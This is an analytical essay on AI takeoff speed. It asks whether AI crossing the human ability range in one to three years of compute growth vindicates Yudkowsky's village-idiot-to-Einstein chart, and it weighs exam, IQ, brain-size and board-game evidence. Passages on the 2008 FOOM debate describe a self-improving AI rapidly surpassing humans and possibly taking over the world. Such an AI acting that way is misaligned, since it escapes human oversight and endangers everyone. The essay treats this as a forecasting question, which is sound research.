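# Do AI crossing times of one to three years vindicate the village-idiot-to-Einstein argument?

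## The village-idiot-to-Einstein chart and the claims drawn from it

The village-idiot-to-Einstein argument is about how quickly artificial intelligence might go from the level of a very weak human thinker to that of a very strong one. It is named after a chart in the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The chart places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a line, with the chimpanzee and the mouse to their left and a long empty stretch to their right. Many readers concluded from this closeness that a machine that reaches the village idiot's level will reach Einstein's almost at once.

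The time AI takes to go from the ability of a dull human to that of a brilliant one matters because researchers and governments could use it to study machines of roughly their own ability before they face anything stronger. The chart has no numbers on it, so it cannot show whether they would have an afternoon or decades. A later calculation puts the time at one to three years. That fits neither a gradual rise nor a sudden leap well, since it is far shorter than the decades AI took to get from bad to unbeatable at chess, and far longer than the hours or days that advocates of a sudden leap once spoke of.

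### The terms, and the calculation in one sentence

The *human range* is the span of ability between a very weak and a very strong human, in one skill or in general. The range from village idiot to Einstein is longer than the range from average person to Einstein, but writers on this subject switch between the two without saying so. Ability also has no natural unit. Psychologists measure spread in IQ scores in *standard deviations* (SD), where one SD is 15 points. Chess players use *Elo* ratings, where a 400-point lead means expected odds of about ten to one. Neither unit can be converted into distance on Yudkowsky's line.

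Computing effort can be measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Training compute* is the number of these operations that developers use to train an AI model. The numbers are so large that people count them in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs), or factors of ten, so three OOMs are a factor of 1,000. Developers also find better methods and better data, which let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. This is called *algorithmic progress*. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. A lab that uses ten times as much training compute as before, with methods three times as efficient, has raised its effective compute thirtyfold, or by about 1.5 OOMs.

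With those in hand, the *width* of the human range is the number of orders of magnitude of compute that separate AI at the bottom of the range from AI at the top. The *crossing time* is the calendar time AI takes to get from one to the other. The calculation in one sentence: the human range is two to four orders of magnitude of training compute wide, and dividing that width by the recent yearly growth in orders of magnitude gives a crossing time of about one to three years. (If growth ran at one order of magnitude a year, a width of three would take three years. At one and a half a year it would take two.)

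*Takeoff* is the period from roughly human ability to far beyond it, so it may begin only at about the point where the crossing ends. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from timing one period and reporting the result as the length of the other.

### What Yudkowsky drew

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky starts with the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He calls this scale parochial because people socialize only with other people, whose minds all fall between those two points. On the scale he wants for discussing AI, the village idiot and Einstein are close together. Both sit near the left end, along with the mouse and the chimp, and the line continues to the right with no further marks.

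Yudkowsky places Einstein and the village idiot close together on the chart because their brains have the same parts. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he calls any minor genetic differences between them "engine tweaks". The line shows distance "in the space of brain designs", and he argues that by this measure the two humans are far closer to each other than the village idiot is to a chimpanzee. He adds that a chimp could not tell the difference between them, and that our descendants may not see much of one either.

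But chimpanzees also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Yudkowsky himself uses chimpanzees as a counterexample in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects his online exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, most of it from late 2008. He writes that chimpanzees share 95% of human DNA and much of the gross architecture of the human brain, yet nobody can explain to one that Paris is the capital of France. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) likewise attributes the "great leap in cognitive ability" that separates humans from their ape ancestors to relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization.

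So a small change in design can produce an enormous change in ability. That weakens the chart as a measuring instrument, because minds with similar designs may differ greatly in what they can do. But it doesn't clearly weaken the case for expecting fast AI progress. If small changes produced a great leap in evolution, they might produce one in AI development too.

Yudkowsky knew that not everyone shared his picture. He credits Carl Shulman with noticing that some academics seem to use a different scale when they discuss transhumanism. That scale places the mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman and Einstein at even intervals, in that order. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at Yudkowsky's diagram and told him that "Einstein should be way off on the right".

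Yudkowsky reports that he was speechless. In the essay, he answers that the right-hand side belongs to things like a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, which Einstein did not literally have. This addresses the claim that Einstein is somewhere near the limit of what a mind can be, which Hofstadter may have meant. But he may also have meant that the distance from village idiot to Einstein is long compared with the distance from chimp to village idiot, and the answer doesn't address that. Someone could place the Jupiter Brain far to the right and still think the four marks on the left are wrongly spaced. The essay's only support for the spacing is the anatomy and the chimp who can't tell the difference.

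The chart also has no time axis; its line measures only intelligence. Yudkowsky says he often drew these graphs when lecturing on the intelligence explosion, the idea (which the mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965) that machines able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. His audiences therefore probably saw the chart alongside claims about speed. To infer a duration from the chart, however, a reader has to assume that AI moves along the line at a steady or rising pace, and the essay contains no argument for that assumption.

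### Four claims under one name

People who invoke the argument may be asserting any of four things:

- (a) There is vast room above Einstein.
- (b) The gap between the village idiot and Einstein is small beside the gap between the chimp and the village idiot.
- (c) AI will cross the human range in a small share of the time it took to reach it.
- (d) AI will cross the human range in hours, days or weeks.

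Anyone who holds (d) almost has to hold (c), because AI has taken decades to get near the human range. None of the other claims follows so easily from another. Someone can believe in Jupiter Brains and think the human range is wide, or think the range is narrow and expect AI to cross it slowly.

*My Childhood Role Model* is mostly about claim (a). Much of its support for the claim comes from science fiction, which Yudkowsky admits is the "logical fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence". His better evidence is how badly the human brain is suited to science. Evolution shaped people to hunt deer and argue over the meat. Even with trillions of synapses, a person has to concentrate fully to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If an important insight takes no more than five minutes, a month of sixteen-hour days has room for 5,760 of them, but nobody comes close to that number.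 In the debate, he guessed that a mind that skipped the red herrings and silly ideas would do the cognitive part of science at least a thousand times faster.

Hanson thought this gave Yudkowsky's case little support. He replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Evolution's clumsiness suggests that there are substantial improvements to find, but not how easy it will be to find many of them quickly. This objection counts against (c) and (d) but not (a). It also shows why a crossing time is the wrong kind of evidence for (a). Machines that did general intellectual work far better than the best humans would vindicate (a), even if they had taken a century to go from village idiot to Einstein and another thousand years to improve from there.

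For (b), the main texts are the chart itself and Scott Alexander's restatement of the argument in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Alexander writes that the gap between mice and chimps is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein trivial by any objective measure, including evolutionary work, number of neurons, brain structure, and performance on various tasks. His endpoints differ from those of Yudkowsky, who compared the gap between a chimp and the village idiot with the gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Alexander found the argument really convincing when he first heard it, but the same post looks for reasons why the human range might be wide after all.

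Vindicating (b) requires measuring both the width of the human range and the distance from chimp to village idiot on the same scale. The crossing-time calculation puts the first at two to four orders of magnitude of compute, but it has no term for anything below the village idiot. If the distance from chimp to village idiot were eight orders of magnitude, the human range would be narrow by comparison, but if it were only one, Hofstadter would have been right about the spacing.

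Claim (c) adds timing to the chart but doesn't require progress to be fast. A good example is the explainer *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?*, whose text also circulated in October 2016 as part of *What is superintelligence?* (2016). In its scenario, computers are as smart as rats in 2020, chimps in 2035, the village idiot in 2050, the average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055. By 2060, machines are as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot. Going from village idiot to Einstein takes five years, a sixth of the thirty years it takes to go from rat to village idiot. In the slow scenario that the explainer contrasts with this one, going from human-level machines to machines as smart as Einstein takes fifty years.

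So by 2016, a presentation quite sympathetic to worries about AI allowed five years for the crossing and described the result as moderate. A crossing of one to three years would be faster than that.

A crossing time that is a small fraction of AI's history would vindicate (c), but the size of that fraction depends on when the history starts. Three years is a tiny share of the roughly eighty years since the first electronic computers, but a much larger share of the time since AI systems first showed mouse-level intelligence, a date that would be hard to agree on. The fraction could also be small for a reason unrelated to the chart. If effective compute grew slowly for decades and then quickly, AI would cross even a wide human range in a short time, so evidence for (c) is not necessarily evidence for (b).

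### "Weeks or hours"

The chief source for (d) is a post Yudkowsky wrote on 1 December 2008, during the debate with Hanson. He predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", which he called AI going "FOOM", and explained that fast meant "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He expected this to happen when an AI rewrites its own thinking algorithms and uses the improved ones to find further improvements. The result would be something far smarter than anything else around, able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He distinguished this from "a little Einstein" without robot hands.

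That last remark shows how poorly the prediction fits the chart. The period Yudkowsky's prediction covers ends far to the right of Einstein and starts at the point where an AI becomes able to improve itself strongly and sustainably. On 11 December he put this point at, or probably considerably before, a slightly-more-than-human mind that could write its own textbooks of AI theory. He did not specify where the village idiot stands relative to that point.

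An exchange from the day before shows the gap more clearly. Hanson had summarized the view as a single AI growing "within roughly a week" from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world, which he guessed meant more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth. He was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic product, rather than training compute. Yudkowsky answered that twenty in a week did not sound right, unless Hanson meant the tail end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected "some number of years" to push the AI up to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, then more. A forecast of slow years followed by a fast week is coherent, and if AI passes the village idiot and Einstein during the slow years, a crossing of one to three years can precede a one-week FOOM.

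Yudkowsky also said, in the post of 11 December, that his core argument "does not require one-week speed" and would still hold if the FOOM took two years. He reasoned that human units of time have little relevance to a machine. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential operations in a week, about 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, and he regarded that whole span as a narrow window. Hanson pointed out that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of.

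An advocate can fairly cite this passage to show that a two-year crossing was always compatible with the danger Yudkowsky had in mind. But a two-year crossing does not confirm "weeks or hours", which Yudkowsky contrasted with "years" in the same sentence. Only an observed crossing of a few weeks or less would vindicate (d).

Alexander put dates on the chart's interval between the village idiot and Einstein. The forecasters he criticizes in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* expect AI to reach the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimp in 2030, an average Joe in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. He writes that if AI does reach the mouse in 2020 and the chimp in 2030, then for all we know it could match Joe on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. He offers this as a possibility, not a forecast. If AI progressed at a constant speed, those dates would make the distance from Joe to Einstein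 about 1/7,300 of the distance from mouse to Joe. Yudkowsky's essay does not argue for any ratio.

Bostrom gave the idea its best-known image, in which AI is a train and superhuman machine intelligence is the next stop after the human level, a short distance farther along the tracks. The train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station" and will probably "swoosh right by". Bostrom gives no duration in this passage, though readers often take it as a statement about hours. He denies that anything special about the human level will slow AI down, which fits (c) at least as well as (d), because AI could keep up its speed and still take a long time to cross a wide human range.

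Later writers describe the forecast in roughly the same terms, but with different endpoints. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, recalls the scenarios that were common a decade or two ago. The essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* defines foom before arguing against it, and the reference entry *AI takeoff* defines a "hard" takeoff. Few of the timescales in these and the other sources are for the stretch from village idiot to Einstein.

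| Account | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 2008, in Hanson and Yudkowsky | strong self-improvement | far smarter than anything else | weeks or hours |
| *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* | average person | Einstein | one day |
| Byrnes | "unimpressive" AI | superintelligence | days, weeks, maybe months |
| *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* | one human's capability | a human civilization's capability | days or hours |
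| *AI takeoff* | artificial general intelligence | no fixed point | minutes, days or months |
| The crossing-time calculation | village idiot | Einstein | one to three years |

Only Alexander's illustration stays within the human range, and it covers just the upper part. He seems to have noticed the problem with the others. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he says Yudkowsky expects anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring, but not decades.

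### Which kind of takeoff is one to three years?

The most widely used classes come from the fourth chapter of Bostrom's book. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, he asks how long it will take to get from a human-level general machine intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely and that nobody can exclude a slow one. (Weeks, the longer half of Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours", fall into a hole between fast and moderate.)

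By length alone, one to three years is moderate. Whether it counts as a moderate takeoff depends on what "human level" means, because Bostrom measures takeoff from that point and the term is vague. His opening chapter describes machines that match humans in general intelligence as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. An average person has all of these abilities. If average is the standard, the part of the crossing above that level falls within the takeoff, and if that part alone takes many months, the takeoff cannot be fast in Bostrom's sense. If the standard is closer to the best humans, the whole crossing is over before the takeoff begins, and its length does not establish how fast the takeoff will be.

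Other authors would classify the same three years differently. Tom Davidson, who built a compute-based model of takeoff, predicts about three years from AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. In his review, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander notes that he and others used to call this kind of takeoff "slow", a label Davidson thinks is a misnomer.

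In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth, not by the machine's ability. Takeoff is slow, in his sense, if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. If AI went from village idiot to Einstein in two years, takeoff could still be slow or fast, depending on how quickly people put the machines to work.

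## How wide the human range is in training compute

Nobody has directly measured how wide the human range is in training compute. That would require giving the same tests to a representative sample of people and a series of models that differ only in training compute. Researchers instead have a few estimates of how much a model's ability, measured on a human scale, rises with a given increase in compute. Each estimate comes from a different kind of evidence, and dividing the spread of human ability by any one of them gives a width.

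The estimates use different spreads of human ability, so comparing them requires a common one. This comparison uses a span of six SDs, from three below the average to three above, or IQ 55 to 145. On a normal curve, about one person in 740 lies beyond each end, so the lower end is reasonable for the village idiot but the upper end is rather modest for Einstein. If AI gains one SD per OOM of training compute, the range is six OOMs wide. If it gains three, the range is two OOMs wide. The usual estimate of two to four OOMs therefore requires a gain of 1.5 to 3 SDs per OOM.

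### Exam scores

The most direct evidence comes from exams that both people and language models have taken. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a speculative essay from an AI safety organization, compares OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by converting their percentiles among human test-takers into standard deviations (SDs) from the mean. GPT-4 scored 0.5 SD higher on the reading and math parts of the SAT (for US college admission). Its lead was 1.0 SD on the quantitative part of the GRE (for graduate school), 1.4 on the verbal part, 1.2 on the LSAT (for law school) and 1.9 on advanced-placement calculus. These five gaps average 1.2 SDs.

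GPT-4 also took 10 to 30 times as much effective compute to train, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs more, by Redwood Research's estimate. So the gain is between 0.8 and 1.2 SDs per OOM, and the human range is 5 to 7.5 OOMs wide. Redwood Research settles on about one SD per OOM "with big error bars", which makes the range about six OOMs wide. The error bars are big partly because the exams give different results. The range would be at least 12 OOMs wide based on the SAT alone, and could be as narrow as three based on calculus alone.

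For future progress, Redwood Research prefers a slightly higher rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM, partly because evidence from human brains raises the estimate. At that rate, six SDs take five OOMs. The rate assumes that each OOM also provides three times as many copies of the model and a 25% gain in speed, so developers who used all the compute to increase ability might get a little more than 1.2 SDs.

A later series of OpenAI models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, improved at about the same rate. Each did about one SD better than the one before on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and on the AIME, an American math competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Redwood Research finds it plausible that the step from o1-preview to o1 was also tenfold.

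But Redwood Research is counting compute for reinforcement learning here, the stage in which a model already trained on text is trained further on problems, with rewards for right answers. Suppose this stage was a tenth of o1's training compute. Multiplying it by ten would then have less than doubled the total, a rise of 0.28 OOM. A gain of one SD from that rise works out to 3.6 SDs per OOM of total training compute, which would shrink the human range to 1.7 OOMs. The gains were also in programming and math, the subjects the models were trained on in this stage, so they may overstate any gain in general ability.

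An OOM of reinforcement learning also doesn't add a fixed amount of skill. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on human chess games and then ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models trained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

Exam percentiles compare a model only with the people who take the exam. Applicants to graduate and law schools are a select group, and their scores probably vary less than the whole population's would. If so, a gain of one SD among applicants is less than one SD in the whole population, and the full range is wider than six OOMs. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that human baselines in AI evaluations need more rigor and transparency before they can support meaningful comparisons.

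### Single test questions

Looking at one question at a time gives a much narrower range. Psychologists who use item response theory model the chance of a correct answer as an S-shaped curve that rises with ability. On a typical IQ question, the chance rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, though the span is 25 points for some questions and 70 or more for others. AI scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, follow a similar curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. On most recent benchmarks, scores rise from 10% to 90% over half an OOM to two OOMs, about one on average.

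If 50 IQ points and one OOM of training compute both move a test-taker the same distance up the same curve, then one OOM is equivalent to 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SDs. The 90 points from IQ 55 to IQ 145 would then take 1.8 OOMs. The inputs are rough enough to allow anything from 25 to 100 points per OOM, so the range could be 0.9 to 3.6 OOMs wide.

The logarithm is the well-supported part of this. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that fit S-curves to benchmark scores against the logarithm of compute, and offers a simple explanation. If an answer takes *T* tokens (pieces of words) and the model gets each one right with probability e<sup>−L</sup>, where *L* is its average prediction error above the unavoidable minimum, then the chance of a fully correct answer is e<sup>−LT</sup>. Since *L* falls as a power of training compute, this chance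 follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

The figure of one OOM per benchmark is much less solid. With the usual exponent for language models, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times the compute. On their formula, raising a score from 10% to 90% requires cutting *L* by a factor of 22, which would take almost nine OOMs. At 50 IQ points per nine OOMs, the human range would be about sixteen OOMs wide. The formula is an idealization that treats tokens as independent, and scores on real benchmarks rise much faster than it implies. But the faster rise probably comes from better data and training on similar problems, and it is hard to determine how much extra compute would have had the same effect.

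Scores on whole IQ tests have also risen more slowly than 50 points per OOM. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project gives models questions that should not be in their training data. On these, scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. Redwood Research estimates that effective compute grows by about 1.2 OOMs a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 12 to 17 points per OOM, which makes the human range roughly five to seven OOMs wide, close to the result from exams.

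One defense of the higher rate is that models are uneven. Some test items are much easier for them than for people and others are much harder, so the total score rises slowly while success on any one kind of item rises quickly. That is probably right, but the narrow estimate still isn't a good width for general ability, because a model with Einstein's skill at one thing and the village idiot's at another is only partway across the range. The single-question figure is better suited to a crossing in one narrow skill.

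### Brain size

People with bigger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. In *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, the pseudonymous writer tickybob (2025) uses a toy model to estimate how much bigger a brain would have to be to account for a genius. The number of neurons in the human cortex has a standard deviation of 10 to 17%, and brain volume accounts for 5 to 15% of the variance in test scores. tickybob uses 17% and 5%. For neuron count to explain all of the variance instead of a twentieth, its standard deviation would have to be √20 (about 4.47) times as large, or 76%.

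The brightest of ten billion people should be about 6.5 SDs above average. In the toy model, that person has 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about six, times the average number of neurons. A language model with six times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) needs about 36 times as much training compute to make the best use of them, because the amount of data has to rise about sixfold too. The gap between the average person and a world-historical genius is therefore about 1.5 OOMs of training compute.

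However, the model can't represent a village idiot, because with an SD of 76%, a person 1.3 SDs below average would have no neurons. One reader, niplav, suggested that the factors behind intelligence might multiply rather than add. If each SD multiplies the neuron count by 1.76, the genius needs about 40 times the average number of neurons and 3.2 OOMs more compute, twice the original number of OOMs. The span from three SDs below average to three above is then 2.9 OOMs. tickybob had defended adding partly because test scores follow a bell curve, but readers pointed out that test publishers scale the scores to fit one.

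Redwood Research makes a similar calculation with different inputs. One SD of brain size is a difference of about 12% and goes with 0.3 SD of IQ. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 SDs, which corresponds to six SDs of IQ. If training compute rises with the square of size, an OOM of compute corresponds to only three SDs of IQ. After allowing for uncertainty about synapses and other factors, Redwood Research estimates two to six SDs per OOM, which puts the width of the human range at one to three OOMs. It gives this estimate less weight than the record of actual AI models.

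That seems right, because a difference in brain size is a poor proxy for a difference in training compute. Raphael Roche, another of tickybob's readers, pointed out that a language model can have the same number of parameters before and after training, while its abilities go from nil to very high. He thinks people differ mostly in how their neurons connect. No genius has six times the average number of neurons, so the gap between Einstein and the village idiot comes mostly from something other than brain size. AI developers may or may not be able to get the same effect with little compute.

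### Board games

Chess has a better scale than any exam because people and machines can play each other and be rated on the same Elo list. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, reported that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. She took the human spread to be about 2,000 points, or seven standard deviations of roughly 300 points each. Covering 2,000 points at that rate takes 33 to 67 doublings, or 10 to 20 orders of magnitude more hardware.

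Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found a higher rate for chess programs built between 1957 and 2019, with each tenfold increase in computing power associated with 242 more Elo points. The figure for Go was 246. At 242 points per OOM, Grace's 2,000 points take about eight OOMs. Part of the Elo gain may be due to software, which improved over the same decades as the hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 desktop.

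These figures describe the hardware that classic chess programs used to search through possible moves while playing, not training compute. The width of the human range in training compute can only be measured with programs that learn, such as AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind built to master a game by playing against itself.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Between random play and perfect play, each OOM of training compute added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a slower rate for Connect Four and Pentago, two games of lining up pieces. In these games, playing strength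 grows as the 0.55 power of training compute. Since a factor of ten in strength is 400 Elo points, each OOM of compute adds 0.55 × 400 = 220 points. Neumann and Gros could not explain why the rate for Hex is so much higher, though they suspected the game or the shape of the network.

A gap of 2,000 Elo points would take four OOMs of training compute at the Hex rate and nine at the Connect Four rate. This is only a rough guide, because the 2,000-point figure comes from chess. More recent work supports a linear relationship between Elo and the logarithm of compute, but not any single slope. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the slope for Hex is the same on every board size. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits the same kind of line to single-player tasks, treating a comparison of two agents' scores as a game between them.

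How well a program plays also depends on how much compute it uses during play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small network that learned chess in two and a half days on a single eight-processor machine. Its benchmark rating was 1,658 Elo when it picked moves without searching and 3,251 when it ran 100,000 searches per move. Searching therefore added about 1,600 points, most of Grace's human spread, with no further training. Jones found a regular trade-off between training and search in Hex, where ten times the training compute could replace about fifteen times the compute used during play. Any estimate of the human range's width in training compute therefore assumes a fixed amount of thinking time. If developers also let their models think for longer, AI can cross the range with less extra training.

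Christiano estimated the human range in Go using handicap stones, the head start that a weaker player gets. He guessed that about ten stones separate an unusually bad human from the best, provided both have trained hard. He also guessed that, around AlphaZero's strength, doubling the size of the network is worth about one stone, so the range would span ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000 in network size.

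A factor of 1,000 is three OOMs, in the middle of the usual band, but these are OOMs of model size. A bigger network takes more compute at every step of training, and it also needs more training to make good use of its size. Neumann and Gros found that the best network size grows as the 0.62 power of training compute. Compute therefore grows as the 1.6 power of size, so a network 1,000 times larger takes 4.8 OOMs more compute. Under the rule for language models, where compute grows as the square of size, it takes six. Neumann and Gros worked with tiny networks on simple games, and AlphaZero itself was much smaller than the best size on their trend, so 4.8 is not precise. Still, Christiano's guess supports a width of three only if the amount of training stays fixed while the network grows.

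### People who never trained

The ten stones leave out everyone who has never learned Go. Christiano argued that AI took decades to cross the human range in Go only if that range runs from people who don't play to people who have trained very extensively. He expected a much smaller range if everyone trained extensively, and guessed that the median person could then reach a few amateur dan, the ranks held by strong amateurs.

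One of Grace's readers made a similar point about chess, using the example of a general language model trained further on British history. The extra training would make the model much better at answering history questions, and developers might need 20 years of AI progress to match that improvement by other means, even though the model's general ability may hardly have changed. A grandmaster likewise differs from a beginner in practice as well as talent. The reader added that people may choose competitive games like chess because practice makes such a difference.

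Nobody knows how much of the 2,000-point spread would remain if everyone practiced equally. If half of it did, the range would be 5 to 10 OOMs at Grace's hardware rate and 2 to 4.5 OOMs at the two rates for learned games. Yudkowsky's chart compares brains, so it is fairer to read it as assuming equal training. Someone who wants to know when AI will match a working physicist needs the wider range, because the physicist has training that the average person lacks. Exams fall in between, since most people who take them have studied, but not equally.

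The width of the human range depends on which people are included, even among those with training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into a single scale of capability for AI models. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to this scale by treating each human group as a model. On technical and scientific benchmarks, average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. A range measured from average people to domain experts therefore covers only half the distance from average people to top performers.

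These scores have no compute in them, but dates allow a rough conversion. By the lab's reckoning, frontier models passed average people in late 2022 and domain experts in 2025. At 1.2 OOMs of effective compute a year, that half of the distance took about three OOMs, so the whole distance from average person to top performer would take about six. (It would be circular to predict a crossing time from this width, because the width itself comes from one.)

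The placement of the human groups is also fragile. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had only two to four data points for most of them, and it left out 8 of its 38 benchmarks because their difficulty for people didn't match their difficulty for AI. When it included those benchmarks, the average human ranked above the domain expert. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult science exams.

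### How firm the band of two to four is

The table converts the estimates to the common span of six SDs where possible. For chess and the learned games, six of Grace's SDs are about 1,700 Elo points. The Go estimate still covers ten stones, because nobody has worked out how many SDs that is.

| Evidence | Ability gained per OOM | Width in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Exams, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (Redwood Research) | 0.8 to 1.2 SDs | 5 to 7.5 |
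| Whole IQ tests, 2024 to 2026 | 12 to 17 IQ points | 5 to 7 |
| Single test questions | 25 to 100 IQ points | 0.9 to 3.6 |
| Brain size (Redwood Research) | 2 to 6 SDs | 1 to 3 |
| One AlphaGo Zero training run (Redwood Research) | 2 to 4 SDs | 1.5 to 3 |
| Learned board games (Jones; Neumann and Gros) | 220 to 500 Elo | 3.4 to 7.7 |
| Go, ten stones (Christiano) | 1.7 to 2.1 stones | 4.8 to 6 |
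| Chess hardware, not training (Grace) | 100 to 200 Elo | 8.5 to 17 |

In his report on takeoff for Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess is that AI will need four OOMs more effective compute to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, which he expects to take three years. It's unclear whether this supports the top of the band, because the four OOMs span a range of tasks rather than a range of people. A system that can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work could be better than the village idiot at some things and much worse at others, so the four OOMs have no clear starting point on the human range.

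The SD may also be the wrong unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that going from IQ 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Redwood Research considers using ranks instead, with each OOM improving a model's rank in a profession by a factor of 20. In a profession of two million people, moving from the top quarter to first place would take 4.4 OOMs by this rule, compared with about 3.6 at 1.2 SDs per OOM. Redwood Research suspects that ranks fit better near the top of the human range, which would make that part of the range somewhat wider than SDs suggest.

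So two to four OOMs is a compromise between kinds of evidence that disagree by a factor of three or more, and nobody has measured it as an interval. The best evidence for it covers a shorter range of ability than the chart does. The exam rate of 1 to 1.2 SDs per OOM gives 2.5 to 3 OOMs from the average person to someone three SDs above. Whole exams and IQ tests suggest five to seven OOMs from village idiot to Einstein, assuming Einstein is only one person in 740. Placing him 6.5 SDs above average, like tickybob's genius, would add about three more.

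## From width to years, and what the quotient measures

The crossing time is the width divided by yearly growth in orders of magnitude, so the choice of growth rate matters as much as the width. Researchers have measured the growth of several things, and the slowest plausible rate gives a crossing time more than ten times as long as the fastest.

### The growth rates

Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. According to its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM a year, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, also uses a fivefold rate.

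This is an average since 2020, and recent growth may be slower. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, from mid-2025, though labs seldom publish the size of their runs.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year, so compute grows roughly fivefold a year. In orders of magnitude, spending contributes about 0.54 a year and better value contributes 0.17. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the AI company Anthropic paid $433 million for compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

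The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year (0.40 OOM), though it grew about sixfold in 2023. Leading labs can outgrow the chip industry as long as they keep taking a larger share of the world's chips, but they can't do that forever. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the labs' growth may depend more directly on total chip production.

The third rate is algorithmic progress, usually given as threefold a year (0.48 OOM). Epoch AI's dashboard has no figure for it. The threefold figure goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they collected over 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Epoch AI later used threefold, with a range of two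 to six, to estimate how long training runs can usefully last.

A width is the increase in compute that AI would need if its methods stayed the same. Better methods cover part of that distance without more compute, so the calculation should use the growth of effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress. That rate is 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year, or 1.18 OOMs. Redwood Research uses the same figure.

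The table gives crossing times in years. It includes a width of six OOMs because whole exams and IQ tests suggest about that width.

| What grows | OOMs a year | 2 OOMs wide | 3 OOMs wide | 4 OOMs wide | 6 OOMs wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone (5×) | 0.70 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Training compute (5×) and algorithms (3×) | 1.18 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Training compute (5×) and algorithms (10×) | 1.70 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
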